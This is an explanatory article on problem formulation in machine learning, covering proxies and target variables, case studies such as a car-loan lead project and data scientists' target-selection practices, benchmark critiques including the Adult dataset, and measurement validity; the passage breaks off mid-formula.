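# Problem formulation in machine learning

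## What is problem formulation, and what does it produce?

Problem formulation in machine learning means turning a broad goal into a task that a computer can carry out. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one written by a programmer. This requires narrow questions with recorded answers, such as which emails past users marked as spam. Organisations rarely start with such a question. For example, a health system wants to help its sickest patients, and someone turns that goal into the task of predicting patients' medical costs for the next year.

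Problem formulation has four stages. The *overarching problem* is the real-world goal or difficulty that motivates the project, stated in ordinary words. The *research statement* is the narrower question the project tries to answer. The *system specification* defines the system's inputs and outputs, whom they are about, when they are produced, and which decision they are for. The *computational procedure* consists of the data, the quantity to predict, the training method, and the metric for success. Teams seldom go through the stages in order, but every finished system reflects an answer at each stage, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

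### From "good" employees to sales figures

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants to use machine learning to find "good" employees. This goal is uncontroversial but too vague to serve as an instruction, because it leaves open what the employees should be good at, over what period, and in whose opinion. By treating the problem as one of hiring, the employer has also already set aside other possible solutions. A firm with a disappointing sales force might instead look at its pay, training or managers.

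An employer hiring for a sales job may first want personable applicants, but personableness is hard to define and measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the research statement becomes "which applicants will sell the most?", and a good employee is by definition a person with high predicted sales. This definition leaves out personableness and whatever else "good" might have covered, such as honesty towards customers or a willingness to help a colleague close a deal.

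Passi and Barocas end their example there, but suppose the firm then specifies a system that reads an application form and predicts, in dollars, how much the applicant would sell in the first twelve months. Recruiters will interview only the people with the highest predictions. The choice of twelve months puts people at a disadvantage if they build up clients slowly and sell heavily in the third year. The firm has also chosen to score applicants one at a time, so if its sales come from pairs or teams, the
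scores will miss how much people improve each other's work. And because the scores determine who gets an interview, applicants with low scores can't make up for them by impressing an interviewer.

The computational procedure takes some vocabulary from *supervised learning*, the branch of machine learning in which every example comes with its answer. Say the firm has records on 500 people it once hired. For each of them it holds *features*, the facts available at the time of application (years of experience, say, and the score on a written test), and a *label*, the amount the person went on to sell. The quantity that the labels record, first-year sales, is the *target variable*. Developers put 100 of the 500 aside as *test data* and keep the other 400 as *training data*. They pick a form for the rule, for instance a weighted sum of the features, and a program adjusts the weights until some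 number that sums up the errors on the training data is as small as it can get. That number is the *objective function*. A common choice is the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²,

where n is the number of people, Yᵢ is what person i sold and f(Xᵢ) is what the rule predicts from that person's features.

The developers then run the finished rule, or *model*, on the 100 people they set aside and compare its predictions with the recorded sales. They need fresh cases because a program can fit chance patterns in the 400 that will not recur among new applicants. To turn predictions into decisions, somebody sets a *threshold*, perhaps $300,000, and recruiters invite everyone whose predicted sales are above it.

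More information is lost at this stage. The 500 records do not include applicants the firm turned away, because they never sold anything for it. People who quit after four months have no first-year total, so the developers must either leave them out or make up a rule for them. A total also depends on the territory a manager assigned, which the labels do not record. The employer wanted good people, but the program minimises the squared error in first-year dollar sales among people the firm hired and kept.

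### What data can test and what they cannot

Notation from *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) makes the weak point in this chain easier to see.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | the intended outcome, which the developers mean to capture | being a good salesperson |
| U | the recorded outcomes, everything on file about how past cases turned out | orders, refunds, complaints, supervisors' ratings, leaving dates |
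| Y = g(U) | the target variable, which developers build from U by a rule g | orders minus refunds over twelve months |
| X | the features | experience, test score and the rest of the application form |
| f(X) | the model's prediction of Y | predicted first-year sales |

Y is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for Y*, the thing people care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two more examples, a school that uses graduation as a proxy for academic success and a hospital that uses readmissions as a proxy for quality of care. Social scientists call the intended outcome in such cases a latent construct, something that no one observes directly.

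Testing f is routine. For the 100 people in the test data the firm has both X and Y, so it can put f(X) beside Y and count the misses. To test g in the same way, it would need Y* beside Y for the same people, and no column in the file says who was good. Guo and colleagues draw the consequence that g can be neither trained nor evaluated on data, and that judging it falls to people who know the field. If one imagines for a moment that Y* had a value on the same scale as Y, the total error for any person splits in two:

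Y* − f(X) = (Y* − Y) + (Y − f(X)).

The test score measures the second bracket. Better algorithms and more data of the same kind can shrink it towards the limit set by chance, but they don't change the first bracket.

The firm could not collect Y* by asking three senior managers to rate every past hire, because the ratings would be one more recorded outcome in U, and the question of whether they capture what "good" meant would come up again. The ratings could still provide evidence about g. If they disagreed wildly with sales, the firm would have reason to think harder about both. But such evidence bears on g only through an argument about what the numbers mean, whereas the test of f is close to arithmetic.

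Bad labels compound the problem because they affect the test data as well as the training data. Passi and Barocas give the example of policing, where developers often use arrests as a proxy for crime even though arrests are a racially biased record of it. A model trained on arrests reproduces the bias, yet it scores well because the test data come from the same arrest records. The score measures how well the model predicts arrests, so it doesn't show the model's errors about crime.

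Changing g alone can reverse a conclusion. The statistician David Hand (1994) gives an example with deliberately simple numbers in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*. An English and a French researcher compare the fuel efficiency of two types of car, with two cars of each type. The English researcher records miles per gallon and gets 1 and 4 for the first type, an average of 2.5, and 2 and 2 for the second, an average of 2.0. The first type appears more efficient. The French researcher records the same runs in gallons per mile and gets 1 and 0.25 for the first type, an average of 0.625, and 0.5 for both cars of the second. Now the second type appears more efficient because it burns less fuel per mile on average. Neither researcher made a mistake; their results differ because the average of a set of reciprocals is not generally the reciprocal of the average.

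The example also applies to supervised learning. A model that minimises squared error predicts averages, so with car type as its only feature it would recommend the first type if the developers chose miles per gallon as Y and the second if they chose gallons per mile. Each model would be the best possible for its own target. Hand chooses between the measures by asking what the buyer wants. Somebody who has to make a particular trip cares how many gallons it will take, which favours gallons per mile. If the buyer wants "efficiency" and cannot be more specific, Hand advises treating both measures as proxies and using only methods that give the same answer with either one, which rules out averages.

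### What a complete formulation fixes

The choice of target variable has attracted the most attention, but a complete formulation also specifies at least the prediction population, the unit, the time horizon, the objective function and the intervention. *AI Thinking* (2024), a framework for people who use AI in their work, gives a more technical list (the task, the form of the output and the signal from which the system learns) and adds that these choices involve normative decisions about what matters. The less technical choices above involve such decisions at least as much.

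The *prediction population* is the set of people or cases about whom the system makes predictions. It may differ from the people in the data, and even when the two match, the choice of whom to include can change an answer. Hand cites a study of sudden infant death in which health visitors offered families extra visits. There were two unexpected deaths among the 627 families who accepted (0.32%), three among the 210 who refused (1.43%), and nine in a control group of 922 without extra visits (0.98%). The death rate among families who accepted was about a third of the control rate. Among all families offered the visits, there were five deaths in 837 (0.60%), roughly three fifths of the control rate. The right comparison depends on whether the question is about families who accept the visits or all families who are offered them. The *unit* is what a single row of the data represents. If a hospital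 makes predictions for admissions instead of patients, a person with five admissions counts five times.

Choosing the *time horizon* often involves a trade-off. Clinicians want warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as early as possible, so they value a prediction twelve hours ahead more than one made six or three hours ahead. But twelve hours before onset, the record contains few signs of sepsis. Guo and colleagues note that a shorter horizon may be further from what the clinicians wanted and still yield the more useful system, because its alarms are reliable. Formulation therefore has to take into account how well Y can be predicted, as well as how close it is to Y*.

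Developers tend to choose the *objective function* out of habit. Hand complains that much statistical work adopts its criterion "by default", without considering whether it suits the purpose. Suppose that four in five past hires with one kind of background sold $20,000 each and the fifth sold $220,000, while hires with another background all sold $40,000. A model that minimises squared error predicts the mean, which is $60,000 for the first group and $40,000 for the second. A model that minimises the absolute size of the errors predicts the median, which is $20,000 for the first group and $40,000 for the second. The choice of objective therefore reverses the ranking of the two groups and changes who gets an interview. Squared error suits a firm that depends on a few exceptional sellers, but probably not one that needs dependable staff for twenty shops.

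The *intervention* is the action that follows from a prediction. It includes the threshold for acting, which training does not supply. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of data scientists in health care and education, gives the example of a team working out with clinicians what level of predicted risk should get a patient recommended for a care programme. The same prediction can serve very different actions. Passi and Barocas discuss universities that predict how strongly each applicant will respond to a tuition discount. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition at some schools, into four smaller awards for richer applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere and who will pay the rest themselves. By one estimate, this brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A university could instead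 use the same forecast to find the students for whom a grant decides whether they enrol at all.

### Formulation, model selection and evaluation

Problem formulation is easy to confuse with model selection and evaluation, which both start from a question that somebody has already posed. Model selection is the choice among candidate rules f once X and Y are in place, for instance between a weighted sum and a neural network. Evaluation usually means measuring how well the chosen f predicts Y on test data. Hand (1994), in *Statistical strategy*, makes formulating the research question the first step, before model selection. Guerdan and colleagues similarly distinguish a prediction task, which maps features to a target variable, from a problem formulation, which ties that task to the project's goals and to the decisions people will make with the output. AutoML software automates data preparation,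 training and model comparison, but the user has to define the problem first.

This order is logical, not necessarily chronological. Teams often change Y after a poor test score, for example by shortening the sepsis horizon from twelve hours to six. They are then using a result about f as a reason to alter g, which may be justified. But the change also alters the question, so even if the score improves, the old and new scores do not measure progress on the same problem.

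### Where the idea comes from

This worry predates the present wave of machine learning. In December 1993, Hand read *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* to the Royal Statistical Society. He criticised his colleagues for choosing techniques with a sound mathematical basis or convenient software without asking whether these answered what the client wanted to know. He calls the result an error of the third kind, the right answer to the wrong question. In one of his cases, the share of men among a psychiatric hospital's patients fell slightly between 1970 and 1975, from 46.4% to 46.2%, although it rose both among patients under 65 (from 59.4% to 60.5%) and among those 65 and over (from 28.4% to 31.9%). The overall share fell because the older group, which had a lower share of men, had become a larger part of the whole. In Hand's view, a statistician who explains this still hasn't helped without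 establishing whether the client wants to know about the hospital's population or about patients of a given age.

Hand thought that matching a client's question to a statistical one was among the hardest parts of an analysis, and that client and statistician share responsibility for it. He offered five tentative principles, mostly distinctions to press the client on, such as whether they are interested in individuals or populations and whether other factors should be held constant. He also admitted that researchers often cannot state their aims precisely, and that the stated hypothesis may only approximate what they want to know. He preferred a rough version of the right question to an exact solution to an irrelevant one.

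In computing, the idea took hold among people trying to use large commercial and scientific databases. *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996) describes a nine-step process that begins with understanding the field of application and the customer's goal. Most earlier research had concentrated on the seventh step, data mining, which is the search for patterns by algorithm. Fayyad and colleagues, citing Hand, remarked that in practice much of the effort can go into "asking the right question" rather than refining an algorithm.

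Industry followed with *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), a manual written for a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS, with funding from the European Commission. It divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Teams may move back and forth among them. In the evaluation phase, they look beyond test scores and check whether a model that already looks good to the analysts achieves the business objective. The manual also distinguishes business goals from data mining goals and calls for separate success criteria for each. In its example, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the matching data mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some personal details and the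 price.

Those two sentences describe different goals. A customer who was going to buy ten widgets anyway gets a high prediction, but sending that customer a catalogue does not increase sales. Chapman and colleagues warn, much as Hand did, against producing "the right answers to the wrong questions", but their own example could be criticised for doing the same. Passi and Barocas argue more generally that CRISP-DM badly underspecifies how to turn a business goal into a data mining problem, and that practical guides tend to treat this step as a conversation that managers and analysts have once, at the start.

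In *Notes on Problem Formulation in Machine Learning*, Google researchers Amironesei, Denton and Hanna (2021) argue that problem formulation has to continue for as long as the system does. They start from *problematization*, the historical and political process by which something comes to count as a problem. On their account, a problem is something people make when it is unclear what they know, and formulating it is a practice of interpretation. A solution does not end this work, because in systems that mix people and technology every solution brings new problems, some of them foreseeable. Their only evidence is a single case, from an interview about how LinkedIn rethought its emails to members, so the paper is better taken as an argument than as a finding.

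Amironesei and colleagues do have a real disagreement with Hand. He thinks the client's question mostly exists already, and a patient statistician can get close to it. If Amironesei and colleagues are right, the client may have no settled question until formulation produces one, and may have a different one after seeing what the system does. The hiring example fits either view. The employer may always have meant something definite by "good" that sales figures missed, or "good" may have had no definite meaning until somebody proposed sales figures and nobody objected. Passi and Barocas lean towards the second view. After fieldwork that included a car-finance project, they concluded that a formulation is a negotiated translation that depends on who takes part and what data they happen to have.

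## How do teams arrive at a formulation in practice?

### From lead quality to a credit score

Passi and Barocas reached that conclusion through six months of fieldwork. Between June and November 2017, one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company and conducted more than 50 interviews with its data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. (Some later papers get the length wrong; Guerdan and colleagues, for instance, give it as eighteen months.)

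The project they describe in detail belonged to a subsidiary they call CarCorp. It collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or a short credit history, and sells these records, or *leads*, to car dealers. CarCorp wanted the dealers to keep buying, so its project manager hoped to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads.

Nobody had a fixed definition of lead quality. Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the analysts narrowed this to *financeability*, meaning whether the dealer could get the person a loan. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so a lead that one dealer could finance might be useless to another. The research statement became "which dealer is most likely to finance this person?", and the system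 would match leads to dealers.

To learn the answer from data, the team needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and it struggled to give them a reason to. The data scientists said the matching task was impossible without more of these records and urged the business side to start collecting them. In the meantime, both teams searched the existing data for a substitute.

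The teams settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. American law kept CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent because CarCorp doesn't make lending decisions. It had approximate scores from business affiliates and lending agencies for about 10% of its leads, or some 100,000 people. Adding these scores as a feature had improved the company's predictions of who could get a loan, so the teams made the scores the target variable and asked whether machine learning could predict them for the other 90%.

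The scores came as ranges, and each supplier drew its ranges differently. One might report 476–525 where another reported 451–500, so somebody had to reconcile the ranges before they could serve as labels. While Alex, a data scientist, was working on this, the analysts came up with a shortcut. According to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. If only that threshold mattered, the task was to sort people into two classes, and overlapping ranges below 500, such as 376–425 and 401–450, could go into the same class. But many leads were in the 476–525 range, where a person's score could be 480 or 520. Alex tried several ways to separate the people above 500 from those below it, and the best models did slightly better than a coin flip.

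More data might have helped. The team tried free tax statistics by zip code, which made no difference. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would improve the model without buying it, and it was only worth buying if it did, so they decided against it. Two months later, with no progress to show, the company halted the project.

By then CarCorp was relying on what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies. A score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, the decision for financeability, and financeability for quality. Errors build up along such a chain. If each of the three proxies matches what it stands for in 90% of leads, and the mismatches are independent, the score agrees with quality for only about 76% of leads, before counting the model's own errors.

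Alex blamed the failure on the data, but Ron, a business analyst, blamed it on the population. People come to CarCorp because they have trouble getting credit. People with good credit tend to resemble each other, but bad credit has thousands of causes, such as a gambling problem or a divorce, and many of them don't appear in the records. Ron thought a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed to tell low scores from slightly higher ones. Passi and Barocas point out that his explanation is entirely about sorting people around a score of 500. It no longer addresses the original difficulty of saying what makes a good lead.

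### Which version was fairer?

The matching version would send each person to the dealer most likely to finance them, so nearly everyone would have some chance of reaching a dealer. The credit-score version might send people with scores below 500 to no dealer at all, even if dealers had financed such people before. But a matching system learns from dealers' past decisions and caters to their preferences, including any prejudices. A credit-score cutoff doesn't depend on those preferences, so it might bring dealers borrowers they would otherwise have passed over. Passi and Barocas conclude that the choice depends on whether one cares more about giving each person the best chance of a loan or about reducing existing bias in lending, and they don't rank the two.

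Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of their system, and that business requirements and the cost and availability of data did far more to shape the result. Both versions also define quality from the dealer's point of view. None of the recorded definitions includes the interest rate a borrower would pay or whether the loan would benefit them.

This is a single project, which Passi and Barocas picked because the work of formulation was unusually easy to see in it. They report seeing similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects.

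### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan and colleagues cover more projects in less depth. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for about an hour each. Each first described how they had chosen a target variable in a past project, then worked through an invented case, such as finding students who are "academically at-risk". In the invented case, they picked a target from a list of outcomes, once before and once after seeing how well models predicted each outcome.

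These data scientists mostly started from data collected for another purpose, rather than starting from a concept, designing an instrument for it and then collecting data, as textbooks describe. They tried out a target, looked for problems and revised it, repeating this until the target was good enough or they gave up. Guerdan and colleagues call this *bricolage*, a word the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used for making things out of whatever is at hand. Their interviewees judged a target by five criteria.

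| Criterion | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | how well the target captures the intended outcome | Patients may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is short of staff, so length of stay is a doubtful measure of how sick they are |
| Predictive performance | how closely predictions match the recorded outcomes | One data scientist required a minimum score of 0.7 on a standard measure before going ahead with a project |
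| Simplicity | how easy the formulation is to explain and maintain | A team that built software to grade school essays gave up a model with several outputs because it made the code less reliable |
| Resource requirements | what the formulation costs to build and keep up | A maths-tutoring team did not want to give pupils extra tests, which would take time from a crowded school year |
| Portability | how easily the formulation carries over to other places | A veterinary team used coarse health information so that its model would work in different clinics |

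When a target fell short, the interviewees used one of five strategies to repair or replace it. The quickest was *piggybacking*, or borrowing a formulation from earlier work. The essay team borrowed its field's usual metric, quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human graders and penalises a miss by the square of its size. The model almost never awarded a six, the top mark, and some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The squared penalty is a likely reason sixes were so rare. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of deserving a six, a 30% chance of a five and a 20% chance of a four. Awarding a six gives an average squared miss of 1.1, and awarding a five gives 0.7, so the five is the safer mark even though the six is more likely to be right. The team switched to a metric that allowed for top marks.

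*Composing* means building one target out of several outcomes. One interviewee wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students and had their school grades and standardised test scores. He or she fitted a model that predicted grades from test scores and used the difference,

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores.

A student whose grades fell below the prediction counted as having a weak work ethic. The measure correlated with staying in college and graduating, which is some evidence in its favour. But a student with a night job or a strict school would also score badly, and might also be more likely to drop out.

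In *swapping*, the data scientist exchanges one outcome for another, as CarCorp did when it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores. Another interviewee, who was predicting complications of diabetes, started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease because it was closely related to the blood and urine markers on file. But those markers overlapped with the definition of the outcome, so it was unclear whether the model had found any real signal. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a new method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

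*Bridging* uses an outcome that is easy to measure in place of one that is hard to obtain, and checks the substitute wherever both are available. The maths-tutoring team wanted to know whether rewriting its lessons had helped weak readers, but it had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. It trained a neural network to predict those scores from how pupils worked through an early lesson, compared the predictions with the scores it had, and then used the predictions for everyone else.

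The smallest kind of change is *refining*, which means adjusting the rules that define a label. A data scientist and a vet wrote rules for deciding whether a pet has a given disease, such as diabetes. They looked for animals the rules had misclassified, added or changed a rule, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. They stopped with about 10% of diseases still mislabelled, because the rules by then covered the main features of each disease.

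### Fixed cutoffs and flexible standards

The interviewees did not hold all five criteria equally firm. Several had a hard cutoff for predictive performance. The 0.7 in the table refers to the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

AUC = P(f(X₁) > f(X₀)),

the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome (X₁) than to one without it (X₀). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Validity had no such floor. Interviewees accepted a less valid target if it made the work simpler or cheaper, and they accepted more when they thought little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance comes down to one number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. Social scientists have developed tests for it, and the interviewees used informal versions of some of them.

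This combination is risky because a team that moves from target to target and stops at the first one to reach 0.7 is selecting targets for their predictability. Each swap can shrink the error that the test score measures, Y − f(X), while widening the gap between Y* and Y, which no score measures. Guerdan and colleagues saw signs of what they call *standard erosion* in several projects, where people relaxed their standards of validity round by round to gain performance or simplicity.

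A project on coeliac disease shows that good performance can hide a serious flaw. The team wanted to flag patients in a general clinic who were at risk of the disease. Its first model predicted the results of coeliac tests accurately, but then one of the data scientists realized that doctors order the test for patients who already look ill. The model had therefore learned to tell sick people with the disease from sick people without it. The clinic needed predictions for all its patients, and the data didn't show how well the model would work on those no doctor had thought to test. The team looked for workarounds, found none that seemed feasible, and dropped the project, although it had strong support and was well on its way to completion.

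CarCorp's project ended because the model performed badly. Passi and Barocas report nothing to suggest that, had Alex's models reached a respectable score, anyone would have questioned whether a credit score above 500 was a good definition of a good lead. The coeliac team's model did reach a respectable score, and the team stopped only because one member had a personal interest in biostatistics. After the project ended, that member came across case-control methods, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as tailor-made for the project's data problem. Someone who had read different material might have released the model, or might have known about these methods in time to fix it.

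The interviews have limits as evidence. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, the data scientists described and judged their own work, and many of the inventive examples come from very experienced people. The clinicians, teachers and managers who took part in these decisions might remember them differently.

### What research papers give as their reasons

Companies usually begin with something they want. Academic researchers have more freedom to choose their problems, and they normally explain the choice in a paper's introduction. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied these explanations in 100 of the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and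 recorded whether it connected the work to a need in society.

Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no such need. Another 17 named one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11 gave a partial explanation, and 4 made a rigorous case. Ninety-eight papers did not mention possible harms, one mentioned them, and one discussed them. The 98 included papers on swapping faces in video and on identifying people in images. By contrast, 96 of the papers promoted their work for its performance, 89 for how well it generalised and 77 for its novelty.

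Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.60 for the ratings of need and 0.79 for harm, which is good enough to trust the broad picture. The interpretation is more debatable. A proof about optimisation may be worth publishing without any social purpose, so the 68 papers that named no need are not necessarily at fault. The 17 are harder to defend, because they named a need but did not argue that their work was connected to it. Birhane and colleagues note that hardly any paper argued for its social usefulness with the rigour the field expects of technical claims.

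A much larger follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Consistent with the earlier findings, it found that computer vision and related fields stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. It cannot show whether papers have become better at justifying a social need, because abstracts seldom have room for such an argument, and Birhane and colleagues had found that keyword searches miss values that writers express indirectly.

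### Benchmarks as ready-made formulations

Researchers can leave out the need partly because somebody else has already formulated the problem. A *benchmark* is a shared dataset with a set task, on which researchers compare their methods. Anyone who downloads one also gets a prediction population, a list of features, a target variable and usually a measure of success. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a benchmark represents a practical use only if its task closely matches that use and its data are representative of what a working system would encounter.

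According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), researchers often choose a benchmark less for its application than for the structure of its data, such as a network or a time series, because the family of methods they are working on needs data of that kind. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that research communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020.

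*Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from ICML 2011, of which 148 included experiments. Of those 148, 55 used datasets from the archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. Researchers had competed for years to classify the archive's irises and mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. Wagstaff also objected to comparing scores across problems, since 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom may want 99%. The same objection applies to using a cutoff of 0.7 for every project. From conversations with colleagues, Wagstaff suspected that ready-made datasets had left young researchers unprepared to formulate new problems, though nobody had measured this.

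Researchers can inherit a prediction task along with a dataset, as they did with Adult, a dataset in the UCI archive. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces it to Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who extracted it from American census records and donated it to the archive in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Kohavi and Becker wanted a resource for comparing algorithms on socially relevant data, so the target did not have to serve any particular decision. Researchers later made the dataset a standard test of whether algorithms treat groups fairly.

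The $50,000 threshold matters a great deal for that purpose. *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that the median American income in 1994 was $26,000, and that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that answered "no" for everybody would be right for those same percentages of each group. Models trained on Adult tend to be more accurate for Black people and women, whereas machine learning often does worse for disadvantaged groups.

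*Retiring Adult* also rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and varied the line from $6,000 to $70,000. Two common fairness rules require a model to predict "above the line" equally often for each group, or equally often among the people in each group who really are above it. Imposing either rule reduced accuracy considerably more with the line near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher's estimate of how much fairness lowers accuracy would therefore have depended heavily on a number chosen in the 1990s for another purpose.

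Researchers keep using the data even though they know about these problems. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult and two other flawed datasets because they are the "de facto benchmark", and adds a newer replacement. *FairRF* (2026) still uses the 1994 data with the $50,000 threshold. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) pairs Adult with a more recent census dataset and sets the newer dataset's threshold at the median, about $38,000. That removes much of the imbalance, but the target is still a yes-or-no question about income, partly because the study's fairness software is built for yes-or-no targets.

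Conferences have since begun to ask about social effects. NeurIPS now rejects without review any paper that lacks its checklist. The checklist, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), covers societal impact among other topics, and authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. *GatedLinear* (2026), a paper on forecasting, answers "no" to whether it discusses positive and negative impacts, because it presents a general method tested on standard benchmarks and any benefits or risks depend mainly on where people use it. This is a single paper, and its answer is reasonable for a general method. But anyone who works on a benchmark could give the same answer, and the people who later apply the method may assume that its developers considered its social effects.

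Papers that do claim a social benefit often support it weakly. In research on languages with little digital text, *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) found several papers that justified a new dataset mainly on the grounds that none existed, while also linking it to a wider social benefit. It asks for evidence of demand or usefulness, because the lack of a dataset doesn't show that anybody needs one. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that researchers should state their social claims openly and defend them. In its view, leaving the claims out wouldn't help, because readers tend to assume that published work is useful whether or not it claims to be.

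### Is improvisation the problem?

The cases from companies, clinics and schools can look like errors caused by improvising. CarCorp's target shifted from lead quality to a credit score without anyone deciding that the change was worthwhile, and the diabetes researcher changed the outcome to suit the features. Social scientists guard against such changes by pre-registering a study, writing down the outcome and hypotheses before they analyse the data. Some researchers have proposed the same for prediction, so that teams would have to settle the target before training a model.

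Guerdan and colleagues think this would do more harm than good. The vet could not have fully defined canine diabetes in advance, because the gaps in the definition only appeared when the rules misclassified particular dogs. The maths-tutoring team would have used test results for every pupil if it could have got them, but school districts often restricted data sharing and more testing would have taken up class time, so the team improvised. On this view, improvisation is a sensible response to limited data, and a rule against it would leave teams with the same data and fewer ways to use them.

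Another argument against strict planning is that fixing a target early, though it prevents drift, also preserves any flaws the target had at the start. The essay team ran into trouble by following an established metric, and resolved it by departing from that metric after students complained. The $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset went unchanged for decades, which did not make it any more valid.

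Still, the evidence that improvisation works is thin. Most of the successes in the interviews were judged successful by the people who achieved them, and neither study compares improvised targets with planned ones. The interviews do establish that people improvise with a firm standard for performance and a loose one for validity. To correct this weakness, Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they start, then change the target as often as they like within those limits. They also call for software that helps teams compare candidate targets. In 2026, Guo and colleagues ran an experiment on choosing targets with software.

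At CarCorp, setting a minimum standard for validity would have meant deciding in advance how closely a substitute had to track dealers' decisions. Too few decisions were on record to train a matching system, but there might have been enough to check whether dealers approved people above 500 and turned away those below. The coeliac team's target, the result of a medical test, was a good measure of the disease, so a minimum standard for the target would not have caught the flaw unless somebody had also asked which patients get tested.

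## How can one tell whether a target measures what was meant?

A team can set a minimum standard for validity only if it can judge validity, and the usual tests of a model don't provide a way to do that. For example, a hypothetical health plan has two groups of members, A and B. Each group has 100 people with one illness, 100 with two, and so on up to five. The plan wants to offer extra support to the 200 people who most need care, meaning those with the most illnesses. But its records contain only costs, and people in group B get less care for the same illness, so care costs $1,000 per illness in A and $750 in B.

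| Illnesses | People in each group | Cost per person in A | Cost per person in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | $5,000 | $3,750 |
| 4 | 100 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| 2 | 100 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 1 | 100 | $1,000 | $750 |

Suppose the developers build a model that predicts cost perfectly, and the plan enrols the 200 people with the highest predictions. These are the members of A with four or five illnesses. Nobody from B gets a place, although 100 people in B have five illnesses and are sicker than half of those enrolled.

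The model scores perfectly on every check against cost. The squared error is zero. If the label is "one of the 200 costliest people", the AUC is 1, with no false alarms or misses in either group. The model therefore satisfies *equalized odds*, which *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package, defines as predictions that don't depend on the group once the true label is known. It is also *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in each group. At a prediction of $3,000 there are 100 people from A and 100 from B, who all cost exactly $3,000. But those from A have three illnesses and those from B have four. Counting places by group would show 200 for A and none for B, which would look alarming, but someone could defend the split by pointing out that the people in A really do cost more.

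Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues had proposed earlier. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still concern them. Better prediction could not fix any concerns that remain, so they usually involve the choice of target.

### Reliability

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence and ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought methods from these fields to machine learning. These methods distinguish *reliability*, whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated, from *validity*, whether it measures what was meant.

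On reliability, Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test–retest reliability, which means that measurements taken at different times should agree if the intended outcome hasn't changed. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started on the date of the claim, so someone paid £1,000 a month could appear to earn £2,000 if two paydays fell within that period. Its developers could have found the error by checking whether a claimant's income came out the same for every starting date.

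Repeating a measurement helps with some errors. If each measurement Yₙ equals the true value plus an error,

Yₙ = Y* + εₙ,

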